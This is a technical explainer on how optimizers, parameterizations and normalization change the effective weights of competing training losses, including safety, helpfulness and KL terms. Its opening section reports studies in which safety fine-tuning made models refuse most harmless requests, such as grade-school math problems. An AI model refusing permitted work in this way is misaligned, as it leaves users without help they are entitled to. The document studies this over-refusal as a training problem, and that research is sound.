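# How optimizers and parameterizations change the weights of competing training objectives

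## Weighted sums of losses and what a weight means

In the later rounds of training a language model, developers usually pursue more than one aim at a time. They want the model to answer ordinary questions well, decline to help with harm, and keep the abilities it already had. Training on one aim alone can fail badly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that rewarding only safety may teach a model to refuse every query. Developers therefore usually combine the aims in a weighted sum. They write a formula for each aim, multiply each formula by a coefficient, add the products, and let an optimization algorithm adjust the model's parameters to improve the total. How far readers can treat the coefficients as the priorities of the training depends on the optimizer, which parameters it can change, and when the training stops.

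*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SAFE-PRO, a method for training models that read both images and text. It targets requests that are dangerous only when the image and text are combined, such as a photo of bleach and an acid toilet cleaner with the instruction to follow the labels. The last stage of training uses a typical weighted objective, with a reward for each conversation and a KL penalty. The reward adds 1.0 for a safe final answer and up to 0.2 for helpfulness, subtracts 0.3 for refusing a harmless request, and includes a small term with a coefficient of 0.05 that favors asking fewer clarifying questions. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, here the model as it was before this stage. The paper presents the coefficients as an ordering in which safety strictly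 dominates.

Leaving the KL penalty aside, the ordering guarantees that every safe answer outscores every unsafe one. The worst safe answer, a needless refusal after the maximum of three questions, scores 0.7, while the best unsafe answer scores 0.275. But this guarantee only covers how single answers rank, not how far training will move the model on each criterion. If every answer the model samples for a prompt is already safe, the safety term adds the same 1.0 to each, so only the smaller terms affect which of those answers training favors.

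The same doubt applies to supervised training, in which the model imitates written answers. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on α times a loss for refusing harmful requests plus (1 − α) times a loss for answering benign ones. They then tested the models on harmless requests, made by removing the harmful intent from the training prompts. One Llama 3 variant refused 3.6% of these before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning at α = 1. At α = 0.2, with four fifths of the nominal weight on helpful answers, it still refused 71%.

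The model's refusal rate depended heavily on the choice of benign data. With about 22,000 generic instructions as the benign set, the model refused 96% of grade-school math problems; with 248 examples that matched the wording of the harmful prompts, it refused 1%. Because the objective sums over examples, the larger set nominally carries about ninety times the total weight of the smaller one at any given α, yet it led to far more refusals.

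### Losses, gradients and the update

A loss is a number that depends on the model's parameters θ and that training tries to make small. A reward with its sign reversed will serve as one. The gradient of a loss, written g, lists its slope with respect to each parameter and so points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Scalarization means combining several losses into one number by a weighted sum:

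L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ)

The coefficients w₁ and w₂, as they stand in the training code, are the nominal weights. Plain gradient descent takes a short step against the gradient of the sum, with a step size η that practitioners call the learning rate:

Δθ = −η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)

*Mask2Shield* (2026), which describes a defense against attacks that prune neurons out of a model, equates the update direction with just such a weighted sum, of a refusal gradient and a KL gradient. For plain gradient descent that is correct. The optimizers in common use for language models, however, first multiply the gradient by a matrix, the preconditioner P:

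Δθ = −ηP(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)

Adam, the most familiar example, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, which amounts to using a diagonal matrix P.

One model dominates another if it is no worse on any loss and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) states that any minimum of a weighted sum with positive weights lies on the front. It also states a partial converse for convex (bowl-shaped) losses: every point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights.

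### Three measures of weight

"How much weight did refusal get?" has at least three answers, and arguments about training can easily slide from one to another.

The most direct meaning of an objective's weight is its effective weight, the multiplier on its gradient in the actual update, relative to the other objectives. Under plain gradient descent, this equals the nominal weight. A diagonal preconditioner P applied to the summed gradient scales both objectives' gradients equally in each parameter, so their multipliers there stay in the ratio w₁ to w₂. But the objectives may not depend equally on the same parameters. If refusal depends mostly on parameters where P is small, and helpfulness on parameters where P is large, refusal's overall effective weight falls relative to helpfulness's, even though its coefficient hasn't changed.

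A developer may care less about multipliers than about what a step does to each loss. To first order, loss i changes by its gradient times the step:

ΔLᵢ ≈ gᵢ·Δθ = −η(w₁ gᵢ·Pg₁ + w₂ gᵢ·Pg₂)

Each objective therefore changes the other's loss as well as its own. *When Losses Align* (2026) similarly shows that, in pretraining by stochastic gradient descent, the effect of a loss's weight on a downstream objective is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients are orthogonal, the loss has no first-order effect on the downstream objective, however large its weight.

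Suppose two losses have equal weights, and their gradients with respect to two parameters are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Plain gradient descent lowers L₁ by 6η and raises L₂ by η. If P multiplies the first parameter's gradient by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, the step lowers L₁ by 0.6η and L₂ by 0.8η. The weights and gradients are the same in both cases, so P alone changes L₂ from rising to falling faster than L₁.

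The remaining measure concerns the finished model: how much of one objective it gives up for a gain in another, the realized trade-off. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the weighted sum. There w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0, so any further small step changes the losses by amounts that satisfy, to first order, w₁dL₁ + w₂dL₂ = 0, and therefore

dL₂/dL₁ = −w₁/w₂

This is the slope of the trade-off at the end of training. With weights of 1.0 and 0.2, lowering L₁ further by a small amount would raise L₂ by five times that amount. An investigator who can measure the slope can also use the formula to infer the ratio of weights that fits the model.

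Where the formula applies, a weight determines how much of an increase in one loss is accepted for a small decrease in another. It is not a share of the outcome, and it depends on the units. If a developer measures a loss per answer instead of per token, its weight must be divided by the length of the answer to have the same effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that KL coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results in human ratings and that the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. This doesn't imply that closeness to the earlier model mattered a hundredth as much as the reward, because the coefficient depends on the scales of the two terms as well as on anyone's preferences. The developers found it by looking at results.

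Some teams choose a target value for a loss term and tune its weight to reach it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tuned the KL coefficient in its safety runs to keep the KL per token near 0.1 for all models. Two such runs can have different coefficients but about the same KL, so comparing their coefficients would be a poor way to judge which policy stayed closer to its reference model.

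### Equal weights on two quadratic losses

The three measures come apart even with one parameter and no preconditioner. Let

L₁ = ½(θ − 1)² and L₂ = ½·9(θ + 1)²

The first loss has its target at +1 and the second at −1. The second has nine times the curvature, so it penalizes the same distance nine times as much. With both weights equal to one, the gradient of the sum is (θ − 1) + 9(θ + 1) = 10θ + 8, and the minimum is at θ = −0.8, nine tenths of the way from the first target to the second.

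At −0.8 the slope of the trade-off is exactly −1, as the formula requires. Equal weights have delivered an equal price at the margin, and anyone who hoped for a compromise halfway between the targets will be disappointed. Other weights give other kinds of equality:

| w₁ : w₂ | θ at the minimum | L₁ | L₂ | What comes out equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | −0.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | the price at the margin |
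| 3 : 1 | −0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | the two losses |
| 9 : 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | the distances to the targets |

The first-order changes in the losses can also differ when the weights are equal. If a run with equal weights starts halfway, at θ = 0, the gradients of L₁ and L₂ are −1 and 9. The first step then lowers L₂ by 72η and raises L₁ by 8η, although the effective weights stay at 1 to 1 throughout the run.

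Even without Adam or another elaborate optimizer, a steep loss changes the model's parameters more than a shallow one with the same coefficient. Developers rarely know the curvatures of a refusal loss and a helpfulness loss in advance.

### The case that optimizers cannot matter

Preconditioners change individual steps, but there is a good argument that they cannot change where training ends. A positive-definite preconditioner P turns every nonzero gradient into a step with some component along that gradient, so the step is never zero. Hence P(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂) = 0 exactly when w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0. Every such preconditioner therefore has the same stationary points, where the weighted gradients cancel and training can stop. In the quadratic example, multiplying the summed gradient by 0.01 or by 100 still leads to −0.8, given a suitable learning rate.

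The argument also applies to a change of parameters. If new variables u describe the same set of models, with a smooth one-to-one map between u and θ, each model's losses stay the same. Gradient descent in u may therefore take a very different path, but the possible minima are the same models.

For a single bowl-shaped problem with fixed weights and enough training, the nominal weights determine the slope at the end, and the optimizer affects only how soon the run gets there. Anyone who claims that optimizers rebalance objectives has to show which premise fails, and there are six candidates.

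If training stops early, it can end where a finished run with different weights would. In the quadratic example with nominal weights of 1 to 1, one step from θ = 0 at a learning rate of 0.05 reaches −0.4, the endpoint of a finished run with weights of about 3.9 to 1. If the preconditioner is halved, the same step reaches −0.2, the endpoint for weights of 6 to 1.

A large network can often fit all its training objectives nearly perfectly, and there may be many minima where it does so. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports supervised experiments in which most methods drove the training loss of every task close to its global minimum. When two losses are both near their minima, their gradients are near zero, the slope formula approaches zero divided by zero, and the loss weights no longer determine which model training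 reaches. That depends on the starting point and the optimizer, and the resulting models can behave differently on new prompts.

The loss weights may change during training. Adam's preconditioner depends on a running average of past squared gradients, so for a while after a change, it still scales updates partly according to the old weights.

Developers may also normalize each objective separately before adding them, which moves the stationary points. In the quadratic example, if both gradients are scaled to length one and weighted equally, they cancel everywhere between the two targets, so a run that starts there doesn't move. If one objective has slightly more weight, the run goes all the way to that objective's target. Where a coefficient sits also matters under normalization. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has one coefficient on a KL term inside the reward and another on a separate supervised loss.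 Rescaling the reward also rescales the KL term but not the supervised loss.

Some terms bypass the preconditioner P. AdamW, a variant of Adam, shrinks the parameters by a small fraction at every step without passing this shrinkage through P. Bypassing P changes the balance between the terms. In the example, if only the first gradient is multiplied by 3, the run ends at −0.5, as it would if w₁ were tripled.

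Finally, the parameterization may restrict the update, as when developers freeze some layers or train only a low-rank adapter, which is a product of two thin matrices added to the frozen weights. Such a parameterization does not map one-to-one onto the full set of models. Training stops when the weighted gradients cancel along the directions in which the weights can still change, even if they do not cancel along the others. The restricted model has its own minima and Pareto front.

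### When a weight acts as a switch

The shape of the Pareto front determines whether adjusting a coefficient can gradually trade one loss for the other. Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, ran gradient descent on the same pair of losses with two different models. In one, increasing the coefficient on the second loss moved the result gradually. In the other, the runs fell into two clusters, each of which optimized only one of the losses, and no coefficient produced a result in between.

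If we plot every attainable model as a point, with L₁ on one axis and L₂ on the other, models with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimizing the total means sliding this line toward the origin as far as it can go while still touching the attainable region. If the front is convex, curving in toward the origin, a small change in slope moves the point of contact a little way along the front. If the front is concave, bulging away from the origin, the line makes its last contact at one end or the other.

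Suppose the front is the quarter circle L₁² + L₂² = 1. The balanced model has both losses at about 0.71, for an equally weighted total of 1.41, while either end of the arc has a total of 1. The balanced point is a saddle, so gradient descent does not settle there. The total rises if both losses get worse together, but falls if the model moves along the front in either direction. Degrave and Korshunova found that changing the coefficient changes how many starting points lead to each end. They add that real fronts tend to mix convex and concave stretches, so a slight adjustment to the coefficient can send a run from one convex stretch to another.

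This is consistent with the point about one-to-one changes of variables, which only relabel the same models and so leave the Pareto front where it was. Degrave and Korshunova instead changed which pairs of losses the model could attain.

It is hard to know whether safety training involves concave fronts. Cai and colleagues report that in early experiments with about equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying unsafely. A concave stretch of the front might produce such oscillation, but so might too large a learning rate. Developers who suspect a concave front can set a limit on an objective instead of giving it a weight. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) keep a model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model while requiring the probability of refusal to stay above one threshold on each harmful prompt and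 below another on each safe one. Their method learns a separate multiplier for every training example. Because a linear penalty can fail on non-convex problems, they add a quadratic term, which bends the straight lines of equal total so that they can touch the front where it bulges outward. In their tests on small language models, the quadratic version worked better than the linear one.

### Tuned weights against specialized methods

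Researchers have worked with weighted sums of losses longest in multi-task learning, which trains one network for several tasks. By 2022 they had proposed specialized optimizers that rebalance the tasks during training, but two studies that year found that these optimizers helped little.

Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, varying French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%. Sampling a task more often has the same average effect as giving its loss a larger weight. All five specialized methods they tried ended on the front that these fixed shares traced. At least one of those methods could in principle have stopped at a balanced point on a concave stretch, so the result is modest evidence that the front in these tasks has no deeply concave stretch. Kurin and colleagues left all weights at one and found that, with ordinary regularization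 such as early stopping or dropout, the plain sum matched or beat the specialized methods in supervised and reinforcement learning.

The two groups disagree about how much the weights matter. On a street-scene dataset where one task's loss was ten times the other's, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs needed a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, also found that weights matter on harder problems. When they trained a network with equal weights to predict eleven properties of molecules, it did 136% worse on average than separate single-task models. Well-chosen fixed weights reduced the gap to 54%, about the same as the best specialized method.

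Fixed weights can do this well when tuned, but their values are harder to interpret because the results also depended on settings outside the weighted sum. In the translation experiments, the choice of a coarse grid of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed. On a dataset of faces, learning rate and weight decay mattered far more than the choice of multi-task method. With English into Romanian, where data were scarce, the training losses showed a clear trade-off front, but the test losses showed none because one split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages. The slope formula describes the losses that training minimizes, and held-out performance may follow a different curve.

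Gama and Grassi had trouble transferring loss weights between runs. They took their fixed weights from the late stages of specialized runs. On the molecule problem, weights from the run with the best learning rate gave deficits of 50% to 95%, and weights from a run with a tenth of that learning rate worked better. They also note that, because of Adam's normalization, a loss weight that can shift the balance in the shared layers has little effect on the decoders, the parts of the network that serve a single task.

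## How Adam rebalances losses whose weights are fixed

Gama and Grassi remark that a loss weight does little in the decoders, which follows directly from Adam's update rule. The rule also determines how the weight still affects the layers that several objectives share. In those layers, Adam can turn a step that would have lowered two losses into a step that raises one of them.

### The update rule

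At every step, the training code adds the weighted gradients:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

Adam receives only this sum, so nothing it does later can treat the two losses differently. It works on each parameter separately, keeping a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

With the usual β₁ = 0.9, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of m, which covers roughly the last ten steps. With β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so at step t Adam corrects them:

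m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

On the first step this gives m̂ = g and v̂ = g² exactly. Adam then moves the parameter:

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here √v̂ is the root-mean-square size of the parameter's recent gradients, and ε is a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Adam multiplies the averaged gradient m̂ by the preconditioner P, a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√v̂ + ε). If the gradient is steady, m̂ and √v̂ are equal in size and the parameter moves by about η, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ is much smaller than √v̂ and the parameter moves less.

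### Where a constant weight cancels

Many multi-task networks consist of a shared body, called the backbone, and a separate output module, or head, for each task. Only one loss depends on the parameters of a given head, so the summed gradient there is just w₁g₁. If w₁ stays constant, m̂ is w₁ times m̂₁, the average that the unweighted gradient would give, and √v̂ is w₁ times √v̂₁. Leaving ε aside, the weight cancels:

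Δθ = −η w₁m̂₁ / (w₁√v̂₁) = −η m̂₁ / √v̂₁

Under Adam, a loss with a coefficient of 100 moves its head as fast as the same loss with a coefficient of 0.01, whereas under plain gradient descent it would move the head ten thousand times as fast.

In the backbone, both losses contribute to the step in each parameter k:

Δθₖ = −η (w₁m̂₁ₖ + w₂m̂₂ₖ) / √v̂ₖ

As with any diagonal preconditioner, Adam keeps the ratio of the two weights the same within each parameter. But the divisor √v̂ₖ differs between parameters and depends on both losses and both weights. Changing one weight therefore changes both the ratio and the divisors, while multiplying both weights by ten leaves the update unchanged.

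When w₁g₁ is much larger than w₂g₂ for a parameter, Adam's divisor is close to w₁|g₁|, so the first loss contributes about η to the step and the second about η·w₂|g₂|/(w₁|g₁|). Doubling w₁ then leaves the first contribution unchanged and halves the second, whereas under plain gradient descent it would double the first and leave the second unchanged. The ratio of the first contribution to the second doubles in both cases, but with Adam, raising the weight of an already dominant loss mostly slows down the other one.

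Language models usually produce refusals and helpful answers through the same output layer, so Adam will rarely cancel the loss weights exactly in safety training. It should cancel them approximately wherever one objective's gradient is much larger than the other's.

### A step that raises one of the losses

Suppose two equally weighted losses, L₁ and L₂, have gradients g₁ = (3, −4) and g₂ = (7, 5), which sum to (10, 1). To first order, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η lowers both losses, changing L₁ by −η(3·10 − 4·1) = −26η and L₂ by −η(7·10 + 5·1) = −75η.

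On Adam's first step, m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so each parameter moves by η against the sign of its gradient. The gradients of L₁ and L₂, (3, −4) and (7, 5), sum to (10, 1), which Adam turns into the sign vector (1, 1). The step changes L₁ by −η(3 − 4) = +η and L₂ by −η(7 + 5) = −12η. L₁ rises even though the two losses still have equal weights.

The two losses' gradients have the same sign on the first parameter, where they add up to 10. On the second parameter, L₂'s gradient is 5 and L₁'s is −4, so they add up to only 1. Gradient descent therefore takes a step ten times larger on the first parameter than on the second. Adam takes equal steps on both, which gives more relative weight to the change in the second parameter, a change that lowers L₂ but raises L₁. Adam's step still lowers the sum of the losses by 11η, but one of the two losses can rise.

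Other weights show how coarse Adam's first step is. The table gives the first-order changes in units of η:

| w₁ : w₂ | Summed gradient | Gradient descent: L₁, L₂ | Adam's first step: L₁, L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | (7, 5) | −1, −74 | +1, −12 |
| 1 : 1 | (10, 1) | −26, −75 | +1, −12 |
| 1.2 : 1 | (10.6, 0.2) | −31, −75.2 | +1, −12 |
| 1.3 : 1 | (10.9, −0.2) | −33.5, −75.3 | −7, −2 |
| 2 : 1 | (13, −3) | −51, −76 | −7, −2 |

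Under gradient descent, the benefit to L₁ grows steadily with its weight. Adam takes the same first step whether L₁ has a weight of 1.2 or is missing from the objective. Once the ratio passes 1.25, the second component of the sum changes sign and both losses fall. This step depends only on the sign of each component, so changing a weight has an effect only if it changes which loss determines the sign for some parameter. In a network with billions of parameters, a small change in weight will usually flip some signs, so the response should be smoother than in this example.

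Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, give the general formula as their Proposition 2:

ΔLᵢ ≈ −η gᵢ·Pm̂

This is the previous section's first-order formula, but it uses Adam's preconditioner and replaces the current gradient with the averaged one. With a single loss and a steady gradient, g·Pg is positive, so the loss falls. With several losses, gᵢ and m̂ point in different directions, so gᵢ·Pm̂ can be positive or negative.

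A lemma in the same paper gives the condition for a reversal. In the example, the product of g₁ with the summed gradient has a positive part of 30 and a negative part of 4. A diagonal preconditioner can turn the total negative only if its largest entry is at least 30/4 = 7.5 times its smallest. Adam's entries on the first step are 1/10 and 1, a ratio of 10. The required ratio grows as a loss's gradient aligns more closely with the summed gradient. A ratio of 3 can be enough when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, but the ratio must be at least 19 when the cosine is 0.9.

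Liu and colleagues argue that Adam's divisors span several orders of magnitude in trained networks, so that even well-aligned objectives meet the condition. But the lemma shows only that some preconditioner with that ratio would reverse the sign. For Adam's preconditioner to do so, its small entries would also have to fall on the parameters where the loss agrees with the sum. There is some reason to expect this, since agreement makes the summed gradient large, and Adam then divides by a large number. The paper demonstrates the reversal on a synthetic problem with two parameters, and how often it happens in real networks is an empirical question.

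A reversal is not necessarily a problem either, since a loss that rises on one step can fall on later ones. Reversals are more worrying when the path of training affects where it ends, as in runs that stop early.

The average m̂ in Proposition 2 also causes a mismatch, because it includes gradients from earlier steps. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, note that with β₁ = 0.9 the current combined gradient contributes only marginally to the update. Methods that compute a conflict-free direction at every step therefore balance the tasks only over many steps. The averaging matters less with fixed weights, since m̂ still combines the losses in the ratio w₁ to w₂. Zhou and colleagues write that lowering β₁ consistently improved results on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but their numbers are mixed. With AdamW,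 switching the averaging off improved one balancing method's score from 23.4 to 19.7 (lower is better) and worsened another's from 6.4 to 10.2.

### Noise, epsilon and clipping

So far the example has used exact gradients. In practice, the training code estimates them from a batch of examples, and the noise in the estimates increases v̂. If a parameter's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ across batches, v̂ settles near μ² + σ².

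Suppose the summed gradient still averages (10, 1), but with a standard deviation of 20 on both parameters. The divisors are then about 22.4 and 20.0, and the average step is −η(0.45, 0.05). L₁ falls by about 1.1η and L₂ by about 3.4η, so the reversal disappears. Noise that is equally strong on all parameters makes Adam's divisors nearly equal, so Adam behaves much like gradient descent with a smaller learning rate.

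Noise in one loss's gradient can slow progress on another loss by raising Adam's divisor. Suppose L₁ has a steady gradient of 1 on some parameter, while L₂'s gradient there averages zero with a standard deviation of 10. At equal weights the divisor is about 10, so L₁ moves the parameter at a tenth of the speed it would have alone. Cutting w₂ to 0.1 lowers the divisor to about 1.4, so L₁ moves the parameter about seven times as fast. The weight on L₂ therefore controls how quickly L₁ improves, even though L₂ doesn't push the parameter in any consistent direction.

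The constant ε limits how completely a weight can cancel. On a parameter that only one loss touches, the exact step is

Δθ = −η m̂₁ / (√v̂₁ + ε/w₁)

so a small weight has the same effect as a large ε. Take a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸. With a weight of 1, the step is 99% of η. A weight of 0.01 gives 50%, and a weight of 0.001 gives 9%. Once the weighted gradient is far below ε, Adam divides by what is practically a constant, and the weight has its full effect again, as it would under gradient descent.

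Such small gradients are plausible in large models. If a model has ten billion trainable parameters and its gradient has length 1, the root-mean-square gradient per parameter is 10⁻⁵. That is a thousand times the usual ε, but a loss with a coefficient of 0.001 would contribute only about ε.

Many training runs also use global gradient clipping, which shrinks the entire gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. Clipping a summed gradient preserves the ratio between the losses at that step because every component shrinks by the same factor. But it changes the effect of raising a weight. Suppose L₁ supplies nearly all of the gradient's length and the gradient is already being clipped. If a developer multiplies w₁ by ten, clipping shrinks the gradient about ten times as much as before. Under plain gradient descent, L₁ then contributes about as much to the update as it did before, while L₂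 contributes about a tenth as much.

Under Adam, a clipping factor that stays the same from step to step cancels out of the update, just as a common weight does. Clipping matters more when each objective has its own batches. If batches of refusal examples have gradients of length 10, batches of ordinary conversation have gradients of length 1, and the clipping limit is 1, only the refusal gradients are clipped, and they enter Adam's averages at a tenth of their nominal weight.

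### Experiments with Adam and gradient descent

Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) seem to have published the first detailed study of this kind of cancellation in multi-task networks, *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*. Adam's step was already known not to depend on the overall scale of the gradient. They proved that a constant loss weight cancels in the heads but not in the backbone, and called this a partial invariance to the scale of the loss.

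They checked the proof on a small network with two heads that both learned to predict depth, but in different units. They multiplied one loss by ten and shrank the other. With the backbone frozen, this rescaling changed the size of the updates under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but left them unchanged under Adam. When the backbone was trained too, Adam's updates to the heads were the same with and without rescaling on the first iteration, then diverged because the rescaled losses had changed the backbone differently. With a separate Adam optimizer for each task, rescaling left the updates unchanged throughout the network.

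According to an appendix, the invariance extends to the backbone if β₁ and β₂ are both zero, but that can't be true when the weights change relative to each other. With both constants at zero, every step is a sign vector like the first step in the example above, and changing the weights from 1 : 1 to 1.3 : 1 reverses one of its components.

Elich and colleagues then compared Adam with SGD plus momentum, which averages gradients but doesn't divide by their size. They used two image datasets and two network designs, trying each optimizer with a range of multi-task methods and ten learning rates. On Cityscapes the tasks were to label each pixel and to estimate depth. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, the network also predicted the orientation of surfaces. The table counts the runs that no other run dominated:

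| Dataset and network | Adam runs on the front | SGD runs on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, SegNet | 5 | 0 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | 10 | 0 |
| NYUv2, SegNet | 11 | 1 |
| NYUv2, DeepLabV3+ | 16 | 6 |

Adam clearly gave better models here, but the counts don't show that balancing the tasks was the reason. Adam may train these networks better even on a single task. All the single-task models in the study used Adam, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

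With equal weights and DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, Adam did 0.8% better on average than separate single-task models, and SGD did 47% worse. With SegNet, both optimizers did much worse than the single-task models, by 79% and 86%. DeepLabV3+ has more parameters that belong to a single task, so the cancellation covers more of the network, which may be why Adam helped so much more there. A variant of SGD that uses only the signs of the averaged gradients, and so has the same invariance in the heads, showed the same pattern, doing 3% worse than single-task models with DeepLabV3+ and 87% worse with SegNet.

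The choice of optimizer also changed which multi-task method did best. With Adam and SegNet on Cityscapes, uncertainty weighting, which learns a scale for each loss, did best, at only 5% worse than single-task models. With SGD, it was 88% worse and ranked near the bottom. The best method with SGD was CAGrad according to the study's text, but PCGrad according to its table; both modify conflicting gradients. All the methods were between 84% and 90% worse with SGD, so their order means little.

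Uncertainty weighting also poses a problem for the view that Adam succeeds through scale invariance. Elich and colleagues show that when its learned scales are optimal, the method divides each loss by its current value. Any constant coefficient then cancels throughout the network with any optimizer. If scale invariance were enough, uncertainty weighting should have worked with SGD too. Perhaps SGD did not learn good scales, or perhaps Adam's advantage comes mainly from giving each parameter its own step size.

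Even the learning rate can change the result of such a comparison. The original CAGrad paper used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 on a two-parameter test problem, where CAGrad succeeded and equal weights failed. Elich and colleagues reran it at other rates. At 0.001, CAGrad needed 57,700 steps and equal weights had not succeeded after 100,000. At 0.1, equal weights succeeded in 709 steps and CAGrad in 802.

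### Normalizing the sum or each loss

Adam normally divides the summed gradient by the size of the sum. A developer can instead divide each loss's gradient by its own size and then add the results, which greatly changes the effect of the coefficients.

Jean, Firat and Johnson (2019), in *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning*, considered ways of training one model on several translation tasks. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying a task's gradient by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by that constant. Under Adam the two differ, because the gradient is scaled before the division by √v̂ and the learning rate is applied after it. With a separate Adam optimizer for each task, scaling the gradients is useless, but scaling the learning rates has its full effect. With one shared optimizer, separate learning rates are a problem because a high learning rate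 on a batch of German sentences also amplifies the French gradients still in the average m.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AdaTask*, apply separate normalization to the shared parameters. Their method keeps its own m and v for each task and adds the resulting steps:

Δθ = −η (m̂₁/√v̂₁ + m̂₂/√v̂₂)

In the two-parameter example, the first step now adds the signs of g₁, (1, −1), to the signs of g₂, (1, 1). The movements on the second parameter cancel, so the total is (2, 0), which lowers L₁ by 6η and L₂ by 14η. These amounts are the same for any positive weights, even 1,000 to 1. To favor L₁, a developer has to multiply L₁'s step after the division. Doubling it gives a total of (3, −1), which lowers L₁ by 13η and L₂ by 16η.

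To measure how unevenly tasks influence a shared parameter, Yang and colleagues average the squares of each task's updates and compute each task's share of the total. They call a parameter dominated when one task's share exceeds 80%. With two tasks, this happens when one task's updates are more than twice as large as the other's, because the measure squares them. With equal weights on Cityscapes, the pixel-labeling task dominated 99% of the shared parameters. After they switched to AdaTask, 93% were well balanced and the remaining 7% were only slightly dominated.

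Better balance usually helped the weaker task and hurt the dominant one. On a synthetic pair of tasks, the weaker task's error fell from 0.217 to 0.070, while the dominant task's rose from 0.011 to 0.042. On Cityscapes, however, depth error fell by 16% and pixel labeling was unaffected.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wanted. One test used WeChat data with four prediction tasks, weighted 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 in the final score, and the most heavily weighted task was also the dominant one. AdaTask had the best unweighted average of the methods tested, but it did slightly worse than equal weighting on the dominant task and had a worse weighted score than CAGrad.

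*MTAdam* (Malkiel and Wolf, 2020) tracks the average length of each loss's gradient in each layer and rescales the gradients to match the length of the first loss's. It then keeps separate averages for each loss but uses the largest second moment in every loss's denominator, so one unstable loss slows the steps for all of them. The rescaling cancels the change in gradient length from a constant coefficient, so the coefficient has no effect after the first few steps.

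Malkiel and Wolf designed MTAdam to make training work even when the loss weights are badly chosen. In one test, they split handwritten digit recognition into ten losses, one per digit, and gave each a random weight between 1 and 1,000. Ordinary Adam reached 88.8% accuracy, not much better than the 85.4% of SGD with momentum. MTAdam reached 97.9%, close to the 98.3% of Adam with balanced weights. The ten losses share nearly all of the network, and Adam's invariance evidently did little to protect the digits with low weights.

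Another test used pix2pix, a method for turning one kind of image into another. It originally gave pixel accuracy a weight of 100 and an adversarial loss, which rewards realistic images, a weight of 1. With both weights at 100, Adam's pixel error on building façades rose from 45.8 to 54.9, while MTAdam's was 46.5. Since MTAdam recovered almost the same result with equal weights, the original 100-to-1 ratio seems to have mainly compensated for the different scales of the two losses, and may have had little to do with how much anyone valued accurate pixels.

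A coefficient in training code can serve either purpose, and normalizing each term separately cancels it in both cases. If a developer multiplies a term by 0.05 to make it a minor consideration, a separate Adam optimizer for that term will still take steps about as large as the main objective's. Separate normalization also changes where training can stop, as it did in the earlier quadratic example, so the slope of the trade-off at the end no longer equals −w₁/w₂.

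| Scheme | What a constant loss weight does |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Acts as a separate learning rate for each loss |
| One Adam optimizer on the weighted sum | Cancels where only one loss has a gradient; elsewhere it sets the ratio within each parameter and alters the divisors |
| One Adam optimizer per loss (Yang and colleagues) | Cancels everywhere, apart from the effect of ε |
| Gradients matched layer by layer (Malkiel and Wolf) | Cancels everywhere after the first steps |
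| One Adam optimizer per loss, with scaled learning rates (Jean and colleagues) | Works in full if it multiplies the learning rate |

Taking a separate step for each task helps only because Adam then divides each task's gradient separately. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (Pascal, Michiardi and colleagues, 2021) alternates independent steps on the different tasks and reports better results than with an averaged loss on three image datasets. When Elich and colleagues ran that scheme with SGD on Cityscapes, it did no better than summing the losses. This is expected because, without the division, small separate steps add up to nearly the same update as one step on the summed loss.

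Normalizing each loss separately takes a lot of compute and memory for large models. Every additional loss requires its own gradient computation and its own m and v, each with one entry per trainable parameter.

### Tests on Transformers

Almost all of these results come from small image models with a separate head for each task. Only a few of the studies used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and none of those few tested safety training. Liu and colleagues used transformers only for medical images.

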